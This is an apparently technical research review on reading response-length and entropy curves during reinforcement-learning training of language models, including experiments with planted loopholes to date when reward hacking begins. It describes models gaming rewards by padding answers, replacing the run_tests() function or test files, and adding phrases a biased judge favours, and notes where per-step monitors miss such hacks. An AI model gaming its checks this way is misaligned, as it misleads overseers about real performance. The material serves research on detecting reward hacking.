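Response length is easy to log at every step, unlike the verdicts of outside judges, but it can rise for at least three reasons. The reward may favour longer answers, the loss may favour them even when the reward doesn't, or the problems may take more steps to solve. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one part of training at a time.

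### Rewards that favour length

Singhal and colleagues attributed 98% of one reward gain to longer answers. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and computed the change in average reward within each bucket. They then averaged these changes, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket, to get the reward gain at equal length.

Suppose training moves a policy from 80% short answers and 20% long ones to 20% short and 80% long. The average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.25 for short answers and from 0.80 to 0.85 for long ones. The overall average rises from 0.32 to 0.73, a gain of 0.41, but the gain among answers of the same length is only 0.05, or 12% of the total.

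The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers grew only from 100 to 120 tokens, the lengths before and after training overlapped more, and the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15%. On a set of synthetic dialogues, that share was 27% with the standard penalty and 19% with the stronger one. Length therefore accounted for most of the gain on both tasks, though the exact proportion depends on the training settings.

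This doesn't show that the extra tokens were useless. A better test is to limit the growth and see whether the answers get worse. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward using its recent mean and standard deviation, answers to open-ended questions reached 128 tokens instead of 230. Simulated judges still preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra 100 tokens made almost no difference to their preferences. On the dialogues, the same change shortened answers from 94 tokens to 82, but the shorter answers won only 41% of comparisons. They were worse there, although not necessarily because of their length.

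The bias came mainly from the reward model. Its scores for open-ended answers correlated with length at 0.72 within a batch. Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation, but the model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little about these answers apart from their length.

Newer kinds of reward can create the same incentive. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, scored a model's reasoning against a list of criteria. A longer response can satisfy more criteria, even with redundant or invented reasoning, so they added a reward term of 1 − (length/L), where L is a reference length. They report that length then stabilized.

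Such a penalty applies equally to useful and useless tokens. If the rubric score has a weight of 1, the length term has a weight of 0.5 and L is 1,000, then it takes 400 extra tokens to cancel the reward for satisfying a criterion worth 0.2. A policy that can satisfy the criterion with 100 tokens of filler still increases its total reward.

### Losses that favour length

GRPO's division by response length can lengthen answers even when the reward ignores length. Without clipping, a response of n tokens with advantage A contributes

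(A/n) · Σ ∇ log π(token)

to the update, where π(token) is the policy's probability for that token and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

Suppose the policy writes two wrong answers to the same prompt, one with 100 tokens and one with 400, each with an advantage of −0.6. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.006 in the short answer and −0.0015 in the long one. This includes the token that ends the answer, so the update discourages stopping after 100 tokens four times as strongly as stopping after 400. The policy therefore shifts towards the long answer, although both earned the same reward.

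For correct answers, the effect reverses. With an advantage of +1.7, the short answer has a weight of +0.017 and the long one about +0.004, so the update favours the short answer. If division by length were the only influence, wrong answers would get longer and correct ones shorter.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Response length rose along with the reward in both runs. Under GRPO, it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed, while the corrected version limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on benchmarks. Because the correction removed both terms, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the derivation predicts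 the difference in wrong answers.

Switching to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) tracked the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately on the Countdown arithmetic game. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer. Incorrect answers first became shorter and then much longer, so most of the growth came from answers that received no reward. Length stayed roughly constant when the model was trained only to imitate its own correct answers. It grew again when training also made the incorrect answers less likely.

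The correct-only version also learned less, reaching about 54% accuracy compared with 71% under GRPO, so its flat length curve doesn't prove that all the growth under GRPO was useless.

Some of the growth in the length of wrong answers may also come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong. Suppose the model gives equal numbers of wrong answers on easy and hard problems, averaging 200 tokens on the easy ones and 600 on the hard ones. The overall average is 400. Once the model solves the easy problems, the average rises to 600, even if it answers the hard ones exactly as before. Tracking a fixed set of prompts avoids this error.

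A loss can also shorten answers. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions about images, changing only the loss between runs. Answers grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. They attribute the shrinkage to GSPO's clipping, which excluded more wrong answers than correct ones from the update. Correct answers therefore dominated the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

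The paper's correction multiplies each response's loss by its length. On text problems, it made answers about 1.5 times as long as under GSPO. A 30-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 11,014 tokens instead of 6,757, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 83.6% instead of 76.7%. Removing a length bias made answers longer here but restrained their growth in the earlier mathematics experiment, so length curves from runs with different losses are not directly comparable.

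### Problems that need more steps

Harder problems can make longer answers worthwhile. In the image experiment, answers grew instead of shrinking when the researchers kept GSPO but added mathematics questions that needed more complex reasoning.

However, growth that helps on hard problems can spread to easy ones. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected problems that the model solved in every sampled response at the start of training. GRPO gets no signal from such problems, yet answers to them became longer, both on training problems and on new ones. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce more checking, became more common on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones.

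Wu and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to hesitate on hard problems, where this helps, and carried the habit over to easy ones. Their runs used GRPO with division by length, so the bias in the loss may have contributed. But responses to the solved problems also grew longer when they trained the same base model by supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither a reward nor GRPO's loss, so neither is necessary for this kind of growth.

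They then tried to remove the unnecessary part. When every response in a group was correct, they truncated any that was more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and scored it again, so a response lost its reward if the cut removed its final answer. This affected only about 0.5% of responses.

The results for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 show how much length it needed:

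| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,299 | 72.4% |
| Trained with an 8,000-token limit | 4,151 | 73.2% |
| Trained with a 4,000-token limit | 2,622 | 65.3% |

The model could do without 60% of its original tokens, but its accuracy was lower under the tighter limit, which cut 75%. This suggests that some of the tokens left after the 60% cut were useful. Training may also have improved the model's reasoning, which would hide some of the accuracy lost by shortening its answers.

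### Answers that get shorter

Falling response length can signal a shortcut. In the run on a single bad example, which rewarded bare final answers, the model stopped showing its reasoning. Yu and colleagues warn that rewarding only the final answer also lets an audio model choose an option without using the recording.

But healthy runs can shorten answers too. *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict what programs do when they run. After a first stage of imitation, the model often wrote long, repetitive reasoning, and about 35% of its responses exceeded the length limit. During GRPO training, that share fell to 5%, average length fell, and mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8. Average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 61% before GRPO to 77% after it. Writing shorter answers was a legitimate way to raise reward, since an answer that gets cut off can't earn the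 reward for being correct.

A model can improve even when its answers become much shorter. In the image experiment, answers shrank sharply under GSPO, but average benchmark accuracy rose from 39.2% to 43.6%, close to GRPO's 44.0%. GSPO also reached 43.6% with the added mathematics questions, which prevented the collapse in length. An alarm for falling length would therefore have flagged an improving run, although a corrected loss raised accuracy further, to 45.6%.

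### Repetition and truncation

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, describe a clearer failure. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores each token. The advantage of a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Repetitive text can score well under this rule because it is easy to predict. If the student gives a repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the advantage is −0.01. If the student gives a token in a real reasoning step a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the advantage is −0.92. Training then lowers the probability of the reasoning token far more than that of the repeated token, even though the teacher's own answers may almost never be repetitive.

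Cui and colleagues compared a successful pair of models with one that collapsed. On three years of AIME problems, the students changed as follows:

| | Successful pair | Collapsed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 11,190 → 9,720 | 1,180 → 8,160 |
| Responses cut off at the limit | 12.5% → 16.5% | 4.1% → 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive responses | 0% → 0% | 4.2% → 38.0% |
| Accuracy | 20.9% → 37.1% | 0.2% → 5.4% |

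The loss and advantage curves converged equally smoothly in both runs. Accuracy rose even in the collapsed run, so an engineer watching only accuracy would have seen slow progress. In a control run, Cui and colleagues excluded truncated responses from the update, and the student recovered from the collapse. Its average accuracy over four competition sets was 13.2% with truncated responses excluded, compared with 10.2% when they were included.

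The problem was also visible before training, when the untrained student's responses were ranked by the teacher's average advantage and split into ten equal groups. For the successful pair, the highest-scoring responses were more often correct and tended to be shorter. For the collapsed pair, they were long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. The pattern of failure was similar with two larger teachers.

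The same check should work with other rewards. An engineer can score a few hundred responses from the starting policy and read the highest-scoring tenth. The check can reveal only behaviours that the starting policy already produces often enough to appear in that sample, so it would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in a thousand responses.

### How to test a length curve

Measuring length separately for correct and wrong answers helps detect a bias in the loss. If wrong answers get longer on a fixed set of prompts while correct ones hardly change, the loss is a likely cause. Truncated responses should be measured as a third group. They usually count as wrong, and they all have the maximum length, so a few can make the average wrong answer look much longer. If 10% of wrong answers go from 500 tokens to a limit of 8,000, the average rises from 500 to 1,250 even though the other 90%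 haven't changed.

With a learned reward model, the bucket comparison estimates how much of the reward gain depends on length. A small gain at equal length can mean padding, but it can also mean the problems need longer answers. Applying the same comparison to the true reward, or to a stand-in such as hidden tests, helps distinguish these explanations. If longer answers earn more proxy reward without doing better on the tests, padding is the more likely explanation.

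Truncation and repetition need their own curves because average length stops being informative near the limit. The collapsed student averaged 8,160 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so its length curve had almost no room to rise and would have looked converged. A simple measure of repetition is the share of ten-word sequences that have already appeared in the same response. The normal level depends on the task, since code and algebra legitimately repeat themselves, so the change from the start of the run is more useful than the level.

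| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers grow, correct ones hardly change | Division by length in the loss | Repeat a short run without the division |
| Reward rises with length but barely at equal length | Reward model's bias, or a real need for detail | Compare hidden tests or outside judgements at equal length |
| Hard problems get longer answers and accuracy rises | Useful reasoning | Limit the length and see whether accuracy falls |
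| Truncation and repetition rise together | Degenerate text that the reward favours | Exclude truncated responses from the update |
| Answers shrink to bare results | A shortcut, or the removal of useless text | Test accuracy on new problems |

### Timing and false alarms

In the run on a single bad example, most of the change in response length came before benchmark accuracy dropped. This comes closest to showing that length can change before true performance falls, but it is one unusual run, and its answers became shorter, not longer. In Verma's search agent, length rose sharply at least 300 steps after the hacking began, too late to give early warning. The experiments on length bias don't settle the question, because none reports a lead time between a change in length and a fall in true performance.

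Response length often changes in healthy runs too. Performance improved while answers got longer in the GRPO runs on mathematics and images, and while they got shorter in the GSPO run on images, the code-prediction run and the successful distillation run. An alarm on any large change in length could go off in many healthy runs. We can't estimate a false-alarm rate from these examples, because researchers often chose to report them for their interesting length curves.

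Truncation separated the two distillation runs better than length did, but its level alone can mislead. The code-prediction run was healthy even though 35% of its responses initially exceeded the limit, while the student that later collapsed started at 4%. A small rise is also weak evidence, because truncation rose by four percentage points in the successful distillation run. A large rise together with growing repetition is much stronger evidence of a problem, though it may appear only after the policy has begun to degenerate.

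## Logged runs and exploration experiments: what falling entropy shows

Policy entropy has the same weakness as response length because it also changes in healthy runs. A policy should become less varied whether it is settling on an exploit or a correct method. Entropy would be a useful warning only if it fell earlier, faster or further in runs that go on to hack than in healthy runs.

### Why learning lowers entropy

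Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how much one training step changes entropy. If each step raises an option's score in proportion to its advantage, then

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), A(a) ),

where π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing option a, A(a) is that option's advantage, and η is the step size. The covariance is positive when likely options tend to have high advantages. Entropy therefore falls when the policy earns rewards for what it already tends to do, and rises when it earns them for something unusual. (For plain gradient steps, π(a)A(a) replaces A(a).)

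Suppose a policy answers a prompt with one legitimate method 60% of the time, another 39% of the time, and an exploit 1% of the time. If only the most common method earns a reward, the covariance between log-probability and reward is 0.125, so entropy falls by 0.125η per step, where η is the learning rate. If only the exploit earns a reward, the covariance is −0.039 and entropy rises by 0.039η. If the exploit later reaches 60%, with the legitimate methods at 39% and 1%, entropy falls by 0.125η per step, the same rate as when the most common legitimate method was rewarded.

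The formula contains only probabilities and advantages, so it can't be used to distinguish an exploit from a correct solution. It also implies that an exploit lowers entropy only after it has become fairly common. This matches the two-behaviour model, which predicts that behavioural entropy rises before it falls.

Cui and colleagues tested the law on a seven-billion-parameter model. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, which suggests that entropy falls mainly on problems the model can already solve, and less on the unsolved problems where an exploit is most valuable.

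In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a covariance approximation predicted the direction of entropy change between neighbouring checkpoints 95.5% of the time, excluding failed cases. However, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues distort their estimate by treating different states as equivalent.

### Entropy and performance in honest runs

Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. In all of their runs, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then continued towards zero. Accuracy on held-out problems followed

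R = −a·e^H + b,

where H is entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8 as an illustration, the relation gives:

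| Entropy (nats) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 40% | 47% | 48% | 50% |

By the time entropy reaches Verma's alarm level of 0.10, the model in this example has made 87% of its total progress, none of it through reward hacking. The alarm might be a good reason to stop paying for the run, but it would not show whether the model was hacking.

Cui and colleagues chose mathematics and coding to avoid reward hacking, and accuracy on held-out problems rose as entropy fell. An alarm triggered by a sharp early drop in entropy would have gone off in all of these runs.

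Checking whether a run departs from the fitted curve requires held-out accuracy, and anyone who has that can see the damage directly. The curve also doesn't apply everywhere. Cui and colleagues note that researchers using other models or training data have seen different patterns, and *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) cites work in which performance improved without a drop in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the correlation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that the entropy curves did not consistently indicate which objectives gave higher accuracy.

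### Entropy can fall for technical reasons

Clipping alone can change a policy's entropy. With ε = 0.2, an update can raise a token's probability from 80% to 96% before clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it can raise a 1% token only to 1.2%. The upper limit therefore favours tokens that are already likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. Two runs with different clipping limits can have quite different entropy curves even if neither involves reward hacking.

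In an extreme example from *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded responses at random, as if by flipping a coin, so there was nothing to learn and no loophole to exploit. Advantages were therefore unrelated to the responses' probabilities, and the covariance law predicts no change in entropy in that case. Entropy fell anyway, because the training used clipping, which the law assumes is absent.

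Some of the fall in entropy in ordinary runs also comes from repeatedly reinforcing tokens that the model has already mastered. *UloRL* (2025) excluded a token from the update if it appeared in a correct response and the model already gave it a very high probability. Entropy then rose in all three models tested, whereas it had gradually fallen under the usual update. This part of the fall therefore reflects growing confidence in familiar text, and a newly discovered exploit would contribute little to it.

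### Falling entropy with a reward plateau

Checking reward alongside entropy can make the warning more specific. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter agent to research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per task. Late in training, entropy dropped sharply and the agent increasingly repeated the same few research strategies. This wasn't a hack, because the measured reward had stopped improving, along with validation scores.

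Tai and colleagues do not treat every fall in entropy as a failure. Their rule requires both of the following at several checks in a row:

H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H,

|a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a.

Here H(u) is the moving average of entropy at step u, a(u) is the moving average of the judge's score for answers at that step, w is the window length, and the two δ values are tolerances. The rule uses the raw score for answers so that bonuses and penalties for the agent's habits can't hide a plateau.

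After the collapse, the researchers went back to the checkpoint from step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus (a term in the objective that rewards varied output) and lowered the learning rate. Entropy eventually recovered, and validation scores rose above those of the original run. So the agent in the original run had stopped improving before it had learned all it could, even though its reward curve looked converged.

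This is only one rescue, in a run that ended at step 25, and it changed two settings at once. The gain may also be overstated. The score was 42.3% in the final validation test, which allowed 75 rounds of tool use, but 35.7% in a separate evaluation on the same benchmark with 50 rounds. If the original run was tested with fewer rounds, part of the gain comes from the extra rounds.

The rule would work poorly as an alarm for hacking, because a spreading exploit keeps the reward rising. One example is the exploit in the two-behaviour model that reaches half of all responses at step 80. With a ten-step window and a tolerance of 0.02, the reward counts as rising from step 43 to step 127, so the rule can't go off again until step 128, when about 99% of responses use the exploit. The rule would also give a false alarm in a healthy run if entropy kept falling after the reward levelled off.

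### Low entropy before training

Entropy may be more useful for predicting which models will fail to learn. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter coding model for different numbers of passes over the same examples, then trained each version with GRPO. Going from the shortest to the longest fine-tuning raised the success rate before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. The version with the highest success rate before GRPO performed worst after it. A low-entropy policy writes nearly identical responses, which receive identical rewards and leave GRPO with no reward differences to learn from.

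They propose a threshold of 0.18 nats for entropy before training, followed by a check on how far entropy falls between steps 10 and 150. The entropy figures below come from the random seed on which they calibrated the diagnostic, and the final column averages three seeds:

| Passes over the examples | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Fall in entropy, steps 10–150 | Best share of problems solved within ten attempts |
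|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | 81% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | 75% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | 67% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | 61% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | 48% |

The threshold flags the worst version, but it also flags the second best and misses the second worst. The later check doesn't correct this, because entropy fell by only 28% in the version with 3.8 passes.

The threshold also doesn't carry over between models. Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and the most fine-tuned version started at an entropy of 0.185 nats and still improved. That model solved 35% to 41% of problems at the start, so its groups usually contained both successes and failures. Aphale and Liu therefore generalize only the ordering, in which lower entropy before training goes with worse results.

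The 0.18 nats figure isn't comparable with a reading on a normal dashboard, because it is the entropy only at the point where the response begins, whereas a dashboard averages entropy over the whole response.

This failure is a collapse rather than a hack. The worst-affected model's success rate fell to 2% by step 200, and its mean reward fell too because the reward was correctness itself.

### Entropy explosion

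Performance can also stall while entropy is high. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit. The higher limit prevented entropy collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, it stayed high and unstable while accuracy levelled off.

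High entropy didn't mean the model was still exploring usefully. Early in training, many of the tokens at uncertain positions were words like "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, most were formulaic words such as "so" and "let".

Wu and colleagues trace the entropy explosion mainly to responses with negative advantages. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO penalises the other 15, and penalising a likely response spreads its probability over the alternatives. They replace the group's mean reward with a quantile as the baseline, so that training reinforces only the rare successes on hard prompts and penalises only the remaining failures on easy ones. This stabilised entropy and improved accuracy, but it would also reinforce a rare exploit that earned reward on a hard prompt.

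### Templates that look varied

Entropy can also look healthy while the model stops paying attention to the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They found it in agents that reason over several turns, and they explain it with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X),

where X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z|X) is the variety of reasoning for a given prompt, which is roughly what a dashboard's entropy measures. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it.

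Suppose a batch has 64 prompts, and the policy has eight equally likely lines of reasoning for each, with none shared between prompts. Then H(Z|X) is log 8, or 2.08 nats, and I(X;Z) is log 64, or 4.16 nats. If the policy instead uses the same eight templates for every prompt, I(X;Z) is zero, but H(Z|X) is still 2.08 nats, so the entropy panel would not change.

To detect this, Wang and colleagues compute how likely the policy is to write each piece of reasoning in response to every prompt in the batch. They then count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts and complete template collapse, the true prompt ranks highest only by chance, 1.6% of the time. A related measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

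They attribute template collapse to prompts on which all responses earn similar rewards. Such prompts provide little information about the task, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still affect every response regardless of the prompt. An entropy bonus can therefore keep entropy at a healthy level while the reasoning stops depending on the question.

Mutual information might also help detect exploits that work on every problem, such as overwriting the test file, because the policy can write the same text each time. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and a model that solves problems legitimately but starts every answer with the same useful checklist would also score lower.

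### Rewarding low entropy directly

The clearest evidence on timing comes from runs in which entropy was the proxy reward. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, trained four models without feedback on whether their answers were correct. They used two rewards, one favouring short responses and one favouring responses with low total entropy. The true reward was accuracy on competition mathematics.

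At first, both rewards generally helped. Under the entropy reward, the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 34.2%, largely because more of its answers fitted within the 4,000-token limit. With further training, accuracy collapsed. The pressure towards low entropy was present both while the model improved and while it failed, so it wasn't enough on its own to tell which was happening.

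To find a better signal, Zhang and colleagues then grouped tokens by how their entropy changed during training and described each response by its average entropy in each group. Around the collapse, responses spread rapidly into combinations that had not appeared before. In most runs this surge came at the same five-step check as the sharp drop in accuracy, and in the rest it came later. The typical entropy within each group stayed fairly level through much of the middle of training. Neither measure gave a useful early warning, and Zhang and colleagues describe the surge as retrospective.

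### Keeping entropy high near a loophole

If falling entropy causes exploits to become fixed, keeping entropy high should prevent or delay them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) comes closest to testing this. The study trained models in environments with loopholes, some planted and others based on historical cases in which an amendment later closed the loophole. Adding an entropy term or a KL term to the objective changed training only marginally.

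Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes output less varied, reduced exploration most consistently. Even then, the models found a substantial share of the historical loopholes. Variety therefore probably helps a policy find loopholes, and high entropy early in a run doesn't rule out reward hacking. However, these results are about discovering loopholes and don't show whether entropy affects how quickly an exploit takes over.

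*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes a similar example from an older kind of reinforcement learning, in which a simulated one-legged robot earned rewards for hopping forward and for staying in a healthy position. With a stronger entropy bonus, training sometimes produced a robot that stood still and collected only the reward for staying healthy. The bonus may have encouraged this, because standing still is a safe choice when actions are noisy. Either way, an entropy bonus doesn't guarantee that a policy will do the intended task.

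It is also unclear how much a hack narrows a model's output. Khalifa and colleagues compared two hacking models in their arithmetic environment. The first, fine-tuned on some hacks before reinforcement learning, hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the likeliest token and 85.0% of the time with normal sampling. The second learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, and sampling made little difference to its hack rate. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had concentrated the first model on one stereotyped hack, while the second kept a broader range of outputs. But sampling would also make little difference to a nearly deterministic model, so measuring the entropy of the hacking responses would be a better test.

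Keeping entropy up seems to help honest learning. Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, their methods raised average mathematics scores over GRPO by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. In an environment with a loophole, the same methods might keep the policy from settling on an exploit, or they might keep it exploring long enough to find one.

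### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares entropy in hacked and clean runs at the same level of reward. This matters because entropy tends to fall as reward rises, and a hack can raise reward quickly. Suppose that at step 100 a hacked run has a reward of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.2, while a clean run has a reward of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.3. If the clean run also reaches an entropy of 0.2 when its reward reaches 0.7 at step 180, the difference in entropy at step 100 reflected only how fast each run's reward rose.

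A clean run may never reach the same reward as a hacking run, since an exploit also works on problems that the model can't solve. One solution is to give the control runs a legitimate shortcut. The hacking runs would have an editable test file, and the control runs would have a permitted library function that solves the same problems and that the policy initially uses just as rarely. Both groups would share the starting model, clipping limits and group size. The covariance law predicts similar entropy curves in the two groups. If entropy fell earlier in the hacking runs, the cause would be something specific to exploits, such as more predictable text.

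The engineer should log entropy separately for rewarded and unrewarded responses, because *Not All Entropy Is Equal* warns that a single average mixes the two. Another set of runs would keep the loophole but hold entropy fixed. If hacking still began at about the same step, falling entropy could not be its cause. If hacking began later, holding entropy fixed might simply have slowed all learning. The engineer could check this by also holding entropy fixed in the runs with the legitimate shortcut.

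*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* already has part of this design, with control runs on an exact reward and seven faulty versions of that reward, each of which corrupts one stage of the scoring. Logging entropy in those runs would be an easy first step. However, outcome-only rewards reached their maximum within a few steps in that paper, so a harder task would be needed to see whether entropy changes first.

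## Runs with planted loopholes: when hacking begins and what moves first

Researchers need to know when a hack began to tell whether entropy or any other signal moved before it. In an ordinary run, nobody knows what the exploit looks like until someone finds it, and by then its early stages are hard to reconstruct. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a loophole. They know what exploiting it looks like, so they can count the exploits at every training step and see when hacking began.

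### A judge with a known bias

Wang and colleagues' setup, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), combines a clean judge with a bonus for one known quirk. They used GRPO and a bonus of 0.5 to train a four-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The four quirks were particular words or phrases, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed format, giving eight combinations of task and quirk. In the health run that rewarded a phrase, the model learned to end its answers with an offer containing "feel free".

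Because a response gets either the full bonus or nothing, the gap between the proxy and clean scores is half the share of responses that show the quirk. The gap therefore reaches 0.08, the lowest threshold tested, when about 16% of responses show the quirk.

Six of the eight runs hacked:

| Task | Quirk | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
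| Health | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the quirk and real success went together in the first 60 steps, before any of these onsets:

odds ratio = (odds of the quirk among successful responses) / (odds of the quirk among the rest),

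where a successful response is one with a clean score above 0.5. When the ratio is above 1, the quirk is more common in good responses, so training that reinforces good responses also reinforces the quirk. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why some quirks take over sooner.

Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. With three runs per task, a random ranking would order the runs correctly in both tasks one time in 36. The pattern doesn't hold across tasks, because the run with the highest ratio, 1.09, had only the third-earliest onset.

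The ratio also fails to order runs with different bonus sizes by when hacking begins. In the health run on words, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to 91 to 70, while the ratio went from 0.79 to 0.91 to 0.87.

Pooling 60 steps can also create an association that doesn't exist at any single step. Suppose that in the first 30 steps 20% of responses succeed and 2% show the quirk, and in the next 30 steps 40% succeed and 6% show it, with no link between the two in either period. The pooled odds ratio is 1.27, only because both became more common over time. Computing the ratio also requires a clean judge and a guess about which quirk to look for, so it could help an engineer rank suspected biases before they spread but won't reveal unsuspected ones.

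Once quirks took hold, they spread at very different speeds. With a bonus of 0.5, the prevalence of the rewarded phrase in health answers rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format quirk took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model to produce each quirk, it succeeded in 66% of attempts for the format and at least 95% for the others, so the format probably spread more slowly because it was harder to write. An alarm 20 steps after onset would therefore be nearly useless for the phrase, though still early for the format.

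The damage varied between runs. The health run on words rose from 42.8 to 44.4 on a health benchmark, but a control run without the bonus reached 47.4. An engineer who compared the trained model only with the starting model would have seen an improvement. The self-praise run fell to 36.1.

The model never hacked in two runs, one that rewarded tone on instruction tasks and one that rewarded format on health questions. Proxy and clean rewards stayed close together throughout both. Wang and colleagues think these quirks are so rare in those tasks that the model would have needed much longer to find them. If so, the runs are not examples of healthy training, because they ended before hacking would have begun.

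### Dating a past onset from the logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find these onsets without the clean score. They built an agent that reads prompts, responses and total scores at steps it chooses, computes its own statistics, and narrows down when a suspicious habit became common. The best version detected all six hacks, with errors totaling 120 steps. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, though the agent's answer for that run, step 383, fell within the range of onsets across thresholds. On four of the runs, the agent cost about five cents each.

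General-purpose coding agents with the same logs also detected all six hacks, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. Monitors that judged each sampled step separately did worse, missing all three health runs. They read three responses, along with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Adding the scores didn't help. A friendly closing line looks normal in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when one sees that it went from rare at step 50 to nearly universal at step 150.

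The best agent dated the onset of the phrase hack to step 86, five steps before the reference date. This doesn't show that it could have forecast the hack, because it had the whole log and could work backwards from hundreds of later responses in which the phrase was obvious. The accuracy of the date can depend heavily on that search. An agent from an early development run recognised a hack but compared mainly the first and last checkpoints, so it dated the onset to step 631 instead of step 116.

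A real test of forecasting could use the same logs, cutting each one off at step 60, then 70, then 80, and recording the first cutoff at which the detector raises an alarm. Running the detector on the two logs without hacking would give a very rough idea of how often it raises false alarms.

### The same recipe with ten seeds

Wong and colleagues built three environments and trained a four-billion-parameter model ten times in each, with and without the loophole. The random seed mainly changes the order of the training data.

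In the coding environment, the model can replace run_tests(), the function that checks its solution. In an earlier version with the same loophole, hacking took hold after about 80 to 100 steps. In later experiments, the timing depended on how hard the problems were. On the standard hard set, where the model could initially solve about 20% of the problems, all ten runs hacked within 400 steps. On an easier set of the same size, where it could initially solve 49%, six of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

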